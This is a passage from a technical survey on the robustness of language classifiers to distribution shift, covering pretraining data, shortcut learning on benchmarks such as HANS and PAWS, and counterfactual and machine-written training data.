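| Common Crawl (web pages) | 27% | −4.8 | −4.6 | −5.9 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| OpenWeb (selected web pages) | 7% | −1.4 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 15% | −1.2 | −5.8 | −1.5 |
| Code and maths | 19% | −0.1 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2 | −0.9 | +2.2 |

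The amount of text removed was a poor predictor of how much performance fell. Removing code and maths barely changed the average, while removing books, a much smaller group, lowered it by 2.7. Text on the same subject as the test wasn't always the most useful. Removing web pages hurt performance on academic questions but removing academic papers did not, perhaps because web pages already cover many academic subjects. Medical papers, however, were hard to replace.

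The researchers trained each model only once, so the smallest differences may be noise. They also report no matching in-distribution scores, so some of the gains from web pages and books may reflect better question answering in general.

Pretraining on more text also isn't always better. Longpre and colleagues filtered C4, a corpus of web pages, for quality by removing the text that looked least like Wikipedia, books and other selected sources. Removing 9% of the corpus raised the average question-answering score by 2.5. Removing more than half still left the average 0.7 above the original, but scores on questions about books fell by 6.7.

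Mayilvahanan and colleagues show why a better corpus doesn't necessarily make a model robust everywhere. They trained one Llama model on C4 and another on FineWeb-Edu, which contains web pages selected for educational content. Both models had an average loss of 3.58 on general text, but on five tests the C4 model's loss averaged 4.78 and the FineWeb-Edu model's 4.04. More than four-fifths of that difference came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The C4 model did slightly better on two of the other tests, which cover everyday situations. FineWeb-Edu seems to have helped mainly on tests that resembled educational text.

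A small artificial experiment suggests how variety might help a model generalize. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, trained four-layer transformers on sequences of meaningless tokens. Each sequence contained one of 100 "facts", pairs of tokens that always occurred together. Each fact appeared in one to nine of the ten kinds of surrounding sequence. The OOD test placed facts in kinds of sequence where they had never appeared during training.

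Every model eventually recalled all the facts in the kinds of sequence where it had seen them. But in some versions of the experiment, models that had seen each fact in very few kinds of sequence never learned to recall it in new ones, however long they trained. More variety slowed learning, so a moderate amount worked best when training time was short.

### Age of text

RoBERTa's apparent resistance to ageing might have come from pretraining on text as recent as the test data. To measure the effect of pretraining date directly, Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on versions of C4 collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled data from different periods, using five tasks from the earlier study by Luu and colleagues.

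Each year between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by an average of 0.41 points, while each year between the fine-tuning data and the test lowered them by 2.84 points, about seven times as much. Fine-tuning on data from the same period as the test didn't remove the effect of old pretraining text. Scores also fell when the pretraining text was newer than the test, but less steeply.

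A loss of 0.41 points a year would add up to about 2 points over five years. When trained on old labels, RoBERTa lost 12 to 17 points less than the LSTM on names, reviews and news subjects. The tasks and models differ, but the overlap in time probably explains only a small part of RoBERTa's advantage.

The age of the corpus mattered less to a much smaller model with 20 million parameters, which lost an average of only 0.08 points a year. The researchers suggest that small models may lack the capacity to use subtle information about time. Larger models can therefore be more sensitive to this kind of shift, even though they score higher overall.

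### Learned preferences

A pretrained model may be able to recognise a useful feature but still rely on a simpler one when it learns a task. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested feature recognition and feature preference separately in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the original, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion.

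They fine-tuned the models on sentences whose labels had two possible explanations. In one task, every positive example had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while negative examples had neither. A model could learn the grammatical rule or look for "the". The test sentences had only one of the two features, which revealed the rule the model had learned. The researchers scored the results from 1, for always following the grammatical rule, to −1, for always following the surface cue. They ran 20 such tasks, each pairing a grammatical feature with a surface one.

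When the labels had only one explanation, most models could learn the grammatical features, even after little pretraining. When both a grammatical feature and a surface cue explained the labels, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly chose the surface cue. Only the original RoBERTa showed a fairly consistent preference for grammar, and it still chose the surface cue much of the time. Among the surface cues, most models ignored sentence length but relied heavily on whether a sentence was capitalized like a title.

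The researchers then replaced a few training examples with ones that supported only the grammatical rule. The model pretrained on 1 billion words switched to that rule when these examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training set. The models pretrained on 10 million and 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and the one pretrained on 1 million words never switched completely. In one task, the original RoBERTa needed only 10 such examples out of 10,000.

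These added examples work much like counterfactual augmentation, so pretraining and augmentation can partly substitute for each other. More pretraining reduces the number of corrective examples a model needs. The sentences came from templates and the features were simple, so the percentages won't carry over directly to real tasks. The original RoBERTa also differs from the other models in the variety of its text, and some of those models were smaller, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for its stronger preference for grammar.

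### Learning from fewer labelled examples

Pretrained models need fewer labelled examples to reach a given ID score. This could make them more robust, because a model that sees fewer examples has less chance to learn the quirks of one dataset. Liu and colleagues tested the idea on 14 datasets and found that it held only sometimes. Larger BERT models needed fewer examples in all three tasks but were more robust only in sentiment analysis. More pretraining text also reduced the examples needed in every task, but did not improve average robustness in question answering.

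Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT with the task worded as a prompt, so that it could answer by filling in a missing word. This improved efficiency and average robustness when there were few examples. The benefit disappeared at about 1,000 examples in natural language inference and 130 in sentiment analysis. Zero-shot models, which saw no task examples, were no more robust than the prompt-based models at the same ID score. Awadalla and colleagues, by contrast, found that zero-shot models were usually above the trend in question answering.

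### The training objective

Pretraining might also help whatever text it uses. Krishna and colleagues tested this by pretraining models only on the text of a task's training set, then fine-tuning them on the same examples with labels. On MNLI, the RoBERTa-sized model scored 31.8% when trained from random weights, 75.1% when pretrained this way, and 80.9% when pretrained on Wikipedia and books.

ELECTRA models pretrained on the task's own text beat those with standard pretraining on seven of ten datasets, despite using 10 to 500 times less text. Since the models pretrained on task text saw no outside text, much of the benefit on these tasks must come from learning to restore or check words.

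These scores are in distribution, though. Krishna and colleagues also tested the pretrained models on other datasets, but they fine-tuned the models again on labels from each one, so this didn't test robustness to a new domain. A large corpus may matter more for that kind of robustness. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, more pretraining text improved out-of-distribution scores in two tasks even when in-distribution scores were equal.

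Masked-word pretraining also resembles augmentation because the model has to repair damaged sentences, as in SSMBA's refilling step. A model like BERT has therefore trained on a great deal of noisy text before fine-tuning, which may be one reason random word edits add so little afterwards.

### Adding noise to pretraining text

Models that predict the next word, including most large language models, usually train on unaltered text. Adding noise could help them when developers run short of new text and must reuse what they have. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on only 75 million tokens of web text, about a fortieth of the recommended amount for its size. They repeated the text for at least 100 epochs (complete passes through the data), continuing while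 the model was still improving.

The table shows each version's lowest loss on held-out text and the epoch when it occurred. After that epoch, the model was overfitting, meaning its predictions on new text got worse as it memorised the training text.

| Change to the training text | Lowest loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of tokens at random | 3.841 | 28 |
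| Reverse half of the sequences | 3.910 | 32 |
| Sometimes predict a later token instead of the next | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 5%, reverse half and sometimes predict a later token | 3.805 | 68 |

The best combination of methods lowered perplexity from about 55 to 45, but combining methods didn't always help. Replacing 15% of tokens while also predicting later tokens gave a loss of 3.995, barely better than no augmentation, probably because the noise removed context needed for the harder predictions.

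Chen and colleagues didn't measure OOD robustness. Their held-out text came from the same web corpus as the training text. On five zero-shot tests, all seven augmented models had higher average accuracy than the ordinary one, between 41.2% and 43.3% compared with 41.0%. But random guessing would score about 40%, and six of the seven did worse than the ordinary model on one of the tests, PIQA. The study shows that noise can help a model learn more from a small corpus, but the effect on a new domain is unknown.

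### Rewriting web text

Developers also use language models to rewrite pretraining text. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) describes an early method called WRAP, which paraphrased web pages in styles such as encyclopedia articles or questions and answers and mixed the paraphrases with the originals. This is augmentation by paraphrase, applied before the model learns any task. Studies of rewriting usually report general benchmark scores, which can't separate effective robustness from better overall performance.

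In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared ways of rewriting web text. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original web text, and averaged the results of 12 benchmarks. High-quality web text alone scored 11.8. Adding encyclopedia-style paraphrases of similar text raised the score to 13.1, and turning the text into maths problems raised it to 15.3. DCLM, the best corpus without rewriting, scored 13.8.

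The form of the new text therefore mattered more than rewording alone. But the benchmarks included maths problems, tables and reading questions, so some of the new formats may have helped because they resembled the tests. As with SSMBA, a larger rewriting model didn't help. Text from a model with 1 billion parameters gave a score of 15.3, while text from one with 27 billion gave 14.8.

Rewriting can also make poor text more useful. For the German model in *From Data to Device* (2026), the developers used another language model to rewrite about 84 billion tokens of web text that had scored low for educational value. The new versions were in the style of textbooks for experts, textbooks for children or blogs. A model trained only on the rewritten text performed about as well as models trained on web pages that had scored higher.

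## Which failures can pretraining repair, and which does it leave?

A model can fail on new data because the data contain something absent from its training set, such as a new kind of product. It can also fail on familiar kinds of text because it learned a misleading rule from biased examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that pretraining helps models extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs but doesn't correct biases in the task's training data. They support this with a theorem about a simple classifier and with experiments on images. The rule holds only partly for language, because a pretrained model can sometimes overcome a bias by learning from a few training examples that contradict it.

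### What training leaves unchanged

The theorem concerns logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the list of features and w the list of weights, the probability of a positive label is 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)). Gradient descent starts from initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on the training data. Each adjustment is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so a feature that is zero in all of them keeps its initial weight.

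Cohen-Wang and colleagues assume that the training inputs leave some directions of the feature space unused and that the training error has a minimum. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent then ends at

w = w*_ref + proj(w_init).

Here w*_ref depends only on the training data, and proj(w_init) is the part of the starting weights orthogonal to every training input. Pretraining changes the starting weights, so it can affect the final model only through proj(w_init).

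Suppose a sentiment classifier has two features: whether a review contains "gripping" and whether it contains "durable". It is trained on film reviews, none of which contain "durable", so the second feature is always zero in training. If three quarters of the reviews containing "gripping" are positive, training moves the weight on "gripping" to ln 3, or about 1.10, wherever it started, and leaves the weight on "durable" unchanged. The table compares a model that starts with both weights at zero with one whose pretraining gave "durable" a weight of 2.

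| | No pretraining | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | (0, 0) | (0.5, 2) |
| Final weights | (1.10, 0) | (1.10, 2) |
| Film review with "gripping": chance of positive | 75% | 75% |
| Kitchen review with "durable": chance of positive | 50% | 88% |

The two models agree on film reviews, but only the pretrained one treats "durable" as praise. If "gripping" were a misleading cue, both models would rely on it equally, because the training data alone determine its weight. Pretraining could also have given "durable" a harmful weight, such as −2, which training on film reviews wouldn't correct.

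Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this idea to distinguish two kinds of shift. In an in-support shift, every test input could plausibly have occurred in the training data, though some kinds of input may become more or less common. For example, if most cats in the training photographs are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, a test set with mostly outdoor cats and indoor dogs still contains only kinds of photograph found in training. In an out-of-support shift, some test inputs could not plausibly have occurred in training, such as photographs taken at night when all the training photographs show daylight. The theorem suggests that pretraining can help only with out-of-support shifts, but it applies to a linear model trained until its error reaches the minimum, so it doesn't prove the same for neural networks.

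### Experiments on images

To test the rule on neural networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted a trend line to 78 image models trained from scratch on ImageNet, then measured how far 55 pretrained models, fine-tuned on ImageNet, rose above it. On ImageNet-V2, a later test set that closely resembles the original, none had more than 1.80 points of effective robustness. The largest model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images. On sketches of the same objects, some of the pretrained models gained far more.

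The researchers also trained a classifier to pick out "in-support" sketches, those that could have passed for ordinary ImageNet pictures. Pretraining gave little effective robustness on these and much more on the rest. The difference remained after they adjusted for the pictures' difficulty, but only 162 of almost 51,000 sketches counted as in-support, so the result for that group comes from very few images.

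Artificial shifts gave a cleaner test. In one, half of the training images had a tint specific to their class and the rest had random tints, while all the test images had random tints. Pretraining gave almost no effective robustness to this shift, but it helped substantially in other tests, where the test images had tints that never appeared in training or were upside down.

If pretraining handles unfamiliar inputs, developers may need only a small training set, which is easier to free of bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A model can therefore use gender as a shortcut for hair colour. The researchers paired each of a set of photographs of women with a copy in which they had changed the hair from blond to another colour, or the reverse. A pretrained model fine-tuned on only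 64 of these images was more robust than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA. Models trained from scratch on the edited images also became more robust, but they needed many more images to reach similar accuracy and generalized less well from women to men.

All of these experiments use images. Editing the photographs resembles counterfactual augmentation in text, but the results don't show that 64 edited sentences would remove a bias from a language model.

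### Counterexamples in language data

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, tested pretrained models on two datasets that expose a reliance on shared words. One of them, HANS, introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), tests whether models trained on MNLI treat word overlap as a sign that one sentence implies another. In many of its pairs, the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply "The manager saw the tourists."

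PAWS tests models that decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The models learn from QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora, in which questions made of the same words are usually paraphrases. PAWS contains pairs in which swapping words changes the meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

The table gives accuracy in percent. The study includes BERT Base with random starting weights, so the comparison with pretrained BERT Base keeps the architecture the same.

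| Model | MNLI (ID) | HANS | QQP (ID) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT Base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa Large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining helped a great deal on HANS, where guessing scores about 50%, but made almost no difference on PAWS. Larger models and more pretraining text helped further on HANS.

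Tu and colleagues traced the gains on HANS to counterexamples to the overlap rule already in the training data. In 727 of MNLI's 393,000 examples, the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. They removed counterexamples, starting with those that had the most overlap. After enough removals, most pretrained models did no better on HANS than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of examples at random had little effect.

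Learning from the counterexamples also took longer than learning the rest of the task. BERT Base stopped improving on MNLI after about three epochs, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. An earlier study that fine-tuned it for the usual, shorter time reported only 53.8% on HANS. A developer who stops training when in-distribution accuracy levels off may therefore lose much of the benefit of pretraining.

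QQP has counterexamples too, but only 247, and PAWS is harder to learn than HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples from each test, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS, but the models struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS, even with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar.

### Does this contradict the rule?

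Taken literally, the rule conflicts with the HANS results. MNLI contains HANS-like pairs, so the shift is at least partly in-support, yet pretraining raised HANS accuracy by 13 to 27 points. Better ID accuracy doesn't obviously explain the gain. ESIM, which also wasn't pretrained, scored 78.1% on MNLI, 10 points above BERT without pretraining, but only 49.1% on HANS. Two models are too few to establish a trend, though, especially since BOSS showed that OOD accuracy on this task can fall before it rises as ID accuracy improves.

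Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a similar exception in their own tests, where pretraining gave some effective robustness when 90% of the training images had their class's tint. They suggest that images with random tints were so rare that the shift was close to out-of-support, and that pretrained models extrapolated better from the few that remained. They interpret the HANS results the same way.

This makes the rule more precise but weaker, because whether pretraining can help now depends on the number of counterexamples as well as on whether the input is in-support. A neural network can fit 727 counterexamples by memorising them or by learning the grammar that explains them. Both reduce the training error, so the starting weights can influence which one happens. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because in logistic regression the training data determine the model's behaviour on every in-support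 input.

Without counterexamples, even the linear model depends on pretraining. If "gripping" and "durable" always appeared together in the training reviews, each update would change both weights equally. The difference between the weights, and therefore the model's preference for one word over the other, would stay where pretraining left it. Pretraining also explains why the original RoBERTa usually chose a grammatical rule over the word "the" in the tests by Warstadt and colleagues. The researchers expect natural language inference to require more pretraining, because it depends on meaning and knowledge of the world as well as grammar. That would explain why pretrained models still failed on HANS once the counterexamples were gone.

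Other studies support the view that pretraining reduces reliance on shortcuts without removing it. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) found that larger models relied much less on word overlap in inference, paraphrase detection and reading comprehension, and traced the difference to the pretrained models rather than to fine-tuning. *Think Twice* (2023) found that models with more parameters and pretraining text generally relied less on biased features in question answering, with some exceptions. It also found that models trained on the OOD datasets themselves remained more biased than people, so relying on biased features can raise OOD scores too.

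Image models can also learn from rare counterexamples. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned transformers on 4,795 pictures of birds, only 56 of which showed a waterbird on land. A model pretrained on 1.3 million images scored 44.6% on its worst combination of bird and background, while a model with the same architecture pretrained on 12.8 million images scored 89.3%. The second model's average accuracy was also higher, at 96.8% compared with 85.9%, so part of the gain may not be effective robustness. The two models' pretraining also used different augmentation.

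Methods that target a bias directly can add to what pretraining provides. On satellite images, Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined pretraining with a method that retrains a model's last layer on balanced data. The two methods corrected mostly different errors, and the combination was more robust than either alone. In language, *UNMASK* (2026) searches a training set for shortcuts and then trains BERT Base to rely on them less. Accuracy on the HANS pairs that shared words but had no entailment rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, but this result varied widely between runs. MNLI accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

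### Wrong labels

Incorrect labels are another fault in the task's own data, so the rule gives no reason to expect pretraining to repair them. Mishra and colleagues ranked transformers as less robust to flipped labels than older models, but their tables appear inconsistent. With 30% of labels flipped, RoBERTa-large scores 88.7% and the better LSTM 82.9% in one appendix table, while transformers score 80.4% and LSTMs 82.9% in the summary table.

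The summary seems to come from another appendix table, where RoBERTa-large scores 69.8% and BERT Large 72.5%. The paper labels the higher scores as maximum validation accuracy but doesn't explain why the others are so much lower. Depending on the table, the best transformer is about 6 points ahead of the best LSTM or about 3 points behind it.

Unstable training may be part of the reason. With 70% of labels flipped, the paper reverses the meaning of the labels, which leaves 30% noise. RoBERTa-large scored 50.9% in this setting, about the same as guessing, while the LSTMs scored around 80%. Because RoBERTa-large can reach 88.7% with the same amount of noise, it probably failed to train properly here. The study used only two film-review datasets and tuned the models lightly, so it is weak evidence that pretraining makes noisy labels more harmful.

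### Shortcuts in fine-tuned large language models

Much larger models still learn shortcuts from small training sets. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. The models scored 92.0% and 92.8% on MNLI. On HANS, they correctly classified at least 99% of the pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, but only 39.2% and 45.1% of the pairs where it didn't.

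Their overall HANS scores, 69.6% and 72.2%, are lower than RoBERTa Large's 77.1%, although both models are far larger and had far more pretraining. A shortage of counterexamples could explain this, since a random sample of 10,000 MNLI examples would contain only about 18 of the 727 that Tu and colleagues counted. The studies also used different fine-tuning methods, so the cause can't be isolated from this comparison.

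Gao and colleagues added a description of the correct approach to each training example, which raised Llama's accuracy on the difficult HANS pairs to 42.3% but lowered Qwen's to 43.4%. A stronger method also penalised the models for giving the right answer when the prompt contained misleading advice. It raised Llama's accuracy to 47.5% and Qwen's to 50.3%, so both models still got about half of these pairs wrong.

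Fine-tuning can introduce a shortcut that the pretrained model relied on less. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021) reports HANS accuracy of around 62% zero-shot and below 55% after fine-tuning on 512 examples. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, produced a more extreme case by adding a fixed marker to every negative film review in a training set. Before fine-tuning, a small Qwen model classified 88% of reviews correctly. Afterwards, it scored about 51% on a test where half of the reviews in each class carried the marker. The pretrained model could already judge sentiment, but fine-tuning taught it to follow the marker.

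RoBERTa's preference for grammar over the word "the" therefore doesn't extend to every shortcut. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes earlier work that helps explain the difference. A model's use of a feature depends on how easily it can extract the feature after pretraining and on how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain. A fixed marker is very easy to detect, and in this training set it always indicated the correct answer.

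The effect is less predictable when models write answers instead of choosing labels. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters on data where either 10% or 90% of examples contained a misleading pattern. Accuracy fell sharply when the pattern was that the correct response was always "no answer", but stayed about the same or rose slightly when the pattern was that correct solutions to arithmetic problems always contained certain common words. Larger models seemed somewhat more robust, but the results were inconclusive.

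Some researchers apply the same idea to changes in a model's general behaviour. Models fine-tuned on insecure computer code can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats this as shortcut learning, in which the model picks up an incidental property of the fine-tuning data along with the task.

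Because these shortcuts come from fine-tuning, undoing part of it can help. Sun and Troitskii split the change fine-tuning made to each weight matrix into components and discarded the smaller ones. For all three models they tested on four datasets with naturally occurring shortcuts, this narrowed the accuracy gap between examples that fit the shortcut and those that contradicted it. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Some of the improvement may simply come from moving the model back towards its state before fine-tuning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point to the related remedy of combining a fine-tuned model with its zero-shot version, which can't have learned the bias from the task data because it never trained on them.

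## Can training data written by language models remove a classifier's biases?

Counterfactual augmentation gives a classifier more training examples that contradict a shortcut. Researchers first paid people to write these examples, then turned to language models, which can write many more. Training on edited film reviews made sentiment classifiers more accurate in new domains, but training on edited inference pairs worked no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Machine-written pairs have done better, although part of their benefit may come from the stronger pretrained models that wrote or checked them.

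### Film reviews edited by people

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit IMDb reviews so that their sentiment label reversed, with as few changes as possible. One reviewer had described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and given the film 3 stars out of 10. A worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and 3 stars to 8. In this pair, the word "sports" appears once with each label, so it no longer predicts either.

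Before the edits, "romantic" was associated with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones, and linear classifiers relied on both words. A support vector machine trained on about 1,700 original reviews scored 80.0% on other original reviews but 51.0% on edited ones, about the same as guessing. When the researchers trained classifiers on both kinds of review, the two words no longer helped predict whether a review was positive.

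The table gives accuracy first for classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews, then for classifiers trained on 3,400 reviews, half of which were edited.

| Model | IMDb (ID) | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 82.4 → 86.1 | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| LSTM, no pretraining | 80.4 → 81.5 | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| ELMo | 82.4 → 85.0 | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
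| BERT | 90.2 → 88.5 | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

Averaged over the three new domains, training on the edited reviews raised the LSTM's accuracy from 66.4% to 79.2% and BERT's by 4.3 points. BERT reached 81.5% without the edited reviews, so augmentation closed most of the gap between a network without pretraining and a pretrained one. SSMBA didn't come close to doing this. BERT's gains are effective robustness, since its accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews fell by 1.7 points. But the training sets were small, and each edit took a worker about five minutes.

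### Edited inference pairs

Kaushik and colleagues also collected edited versions of SNLI pairs. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on 8,300 of these pairs, about 1,700 of them originals and the rest edits. This model did no better on MNLI than one fine-tuned on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. It did do better than one fine-tuned on the 1,700 originals alone, so the edits are useful when they cost nothing extra.

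An edited pair repeats most of the original's wording, so the counterfactual set contained fewer different four-word sequences than the ordinary set (42,500 versus 60,200). Training on the counterfactual set also made one bias worse. In a test that added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis (the second sentence of the pair), the model trained on edits scored lower than both the models trained on ordinary pairs and on the originals alone.

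Joshi and He (2021) explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* how counterfactual edits can do harm. If people always reverse the label by changing a verb, such as "eating" to "drinking", a model can learn to look only at verbs, and may then miss a change from two children to three.

They show this with a linear model. The label is 1 or −1, and each feature equals its strength times the label, plus random noise with variance 1. Suppose the strengths are 0.5 for the verb, 0.87 for the number and 1 for a spurious cue. The table gives the weights that least-squares regression would learn from unlimited data. The error is the mean squared difference between the model's output and the ideal model's output on new text where the cue is unrelated to the label.

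| Training data | Weight on verb | Weight on number | Weight on cue | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Edits to verb and number | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Edits to verb only | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Editing only the verb makes the cue and the number each occur equally often with either label, which removes the regression model's reliance on the number as well as the cue. The result is worse than using no edits.

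Joshi and He found the same problem in real data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs plus 700 edits of a single type. When those edits only inserted words, the model scored 79.3% on other insertions but 55.0% on edits that changed a negation. When trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, it scored 69.3% on the negation edits. Mixing several types of edit raised accuracy on MNLI, even though the training set stayed the same size.

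The effect of the edits also depended on pretraining. On MNLI, BERT scored about the same with edited data (60.2%) as with ordinary data (59.7%), but RoBERTa scored lower with edited data (70.0%) than with ordinary data (73.8%). Joshi and He suggest that a better-pretrained model can already learn from the varied but rare clues in ordinary examples.

Edits can also create shortcuts. Hypotheses containing words such as "not" were mostly contradictions in the original pairs, and the edits strengthened this pattern. On MNLI examples that contain such a word but aren't contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on edited data.

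Human edits may work better for sentiment classification than for inference because a long review contains many irrelevant words, and a worker usually has to change several phrases to reverse its sentiment. In a short inference pair, one change is often enough, so workers can make the same kind of edit repeatedly.

### Counterexamples or distillation?

Language models could make the edits more varied. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model make larger changes to reviews than the minimal edits people had made. Training on the new reviews improved sentiment classification in and out of domain, and in some settings it worked better than training on the human edits.

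But such a gain may occur because the new examples break a spurious correlation, or because they transfer knowledge from a stronger pretrained model (distillation). The same ambiguity applies to SSMBA on a smaller scale, because its refilling model was pretrained.

Researchers could separate the explanations by running the generator, and any model that labels or filters its output, as classifiers on the same tests. They could also have those models label ordinary text and train the small classifier on that. If the classifier improved as much as it did with counterfactual text, writing counterfactuals would be unnecessary. These baselines matter because prompting a model can work about as well as fine-tuning it on augmented data, as Stacey and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini.

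### Writing harder examples with GPT-3

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, used GPT-3 to write inference pairs and people to label them. They didn't ask for counterfactuals. They looked for kinds of reasoning that a trained model found difficult, then produced more examples of each:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on MNLI and take the quarter of examples on which its confidence in the correct label varied most during training.
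2. For each one, find four examples with the same label that the model represents in a similar way. These usually require similar reasoning.
3. Put all five in a prompt and have GPT-3 write new pairs that follow the pattern.
4. Keep the half on which saved copies of RoBERTa, one from each epoch, disagree most.
5. Have two people label each pair, with the option to revise or discard it.

One MNLI example inferred a 95% chance of a defect from a 5% chance of no defect. GPT-3 followed the pattern with a pair in which 1% of seats were vacant and 99% were occupied. For step 4, the researchers measured disagreement as

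σ(x) = max over labels y of SD(p₁(y | x), …, p_E(y | x)),

where SD is the standard deviation and p_e is the probability given by the copy from epoch e. The final dataset has almost 108,000 pairs, and people revised only 3.5% of them.

The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy after fine-tuning on different data. QNLI tests whether a sentence answers a question, ANLI contains examples that people wrote to fool models, and FEVER-NLI comes from fact-checking. The average also includes four tests not shown.

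| Training data | Examples | HANS | QNLI | ANLI | FEVER-NLI | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 78.1 | 52.7 | 32.4 | 68.3 | 60.4 |
| MNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 82.0 | 68.4 | 36.8 | 70.8 | 65.5 |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3 | 81.4 | 41.1 | 70.1 | 71.4 |

Training on WANLI instead of MNLI raised scores by an average of 11 points with about a quarter as much data. Adding WANLI to MNLI worked less well, perhaps because MNLI contains so many easy examples.

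The gains averaged 14.7 points on the five tests that merge "contradiction" and "neutral" into one label, but only 5.0 on the three that keep all three labels. Some of the improvement on the merged tests may come from a change in how readily the model predicts that one sentence follows from another. Many of the eight tests also target known weaknesses, so the average across all eight doesn't estimate the gain under an ordinary change of domain.

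GPT-3's pretraining probably helped by supplying varied text. The gain is unlikely to come from distilling a better classifier, because people chose the labels and GPT-3 could imitate a pattern without solving the task. On BOSS, even the later gpt-3.5-turbo scored well below fine-tuned models on MNLI. Careful selection and new human labels may also account for much of the gain, since Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to test the parts of their method separately.

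GPT-3 also introduced patterns of its own into the data. A classifier given only the hypotheses scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on an equally large sample of MNLI, where guessing would score about 33%. WANLI is therefore less biased in this respect, but different words, such as "second" and "was", correlate with particular labels. GPT-3 was also poor at writing contradictions, which make up only 15% of the dataset.

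### Filtering out biased examples

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, removed biased examples automatically. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write new pairs in the style of SNLI or MNLI, and used RoBERTa-large to discard pairs whose labels looked wrong. They then measured how strongly simple features, such as single words or the length of the hypothesis, predicted each label. For a feature x and label l, the measure is

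z(x, l) = (p̂(l | x) − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

where n is the number of examples with the feature, p̂(l | x) is the share of them with the label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is 1/3 with three labels.

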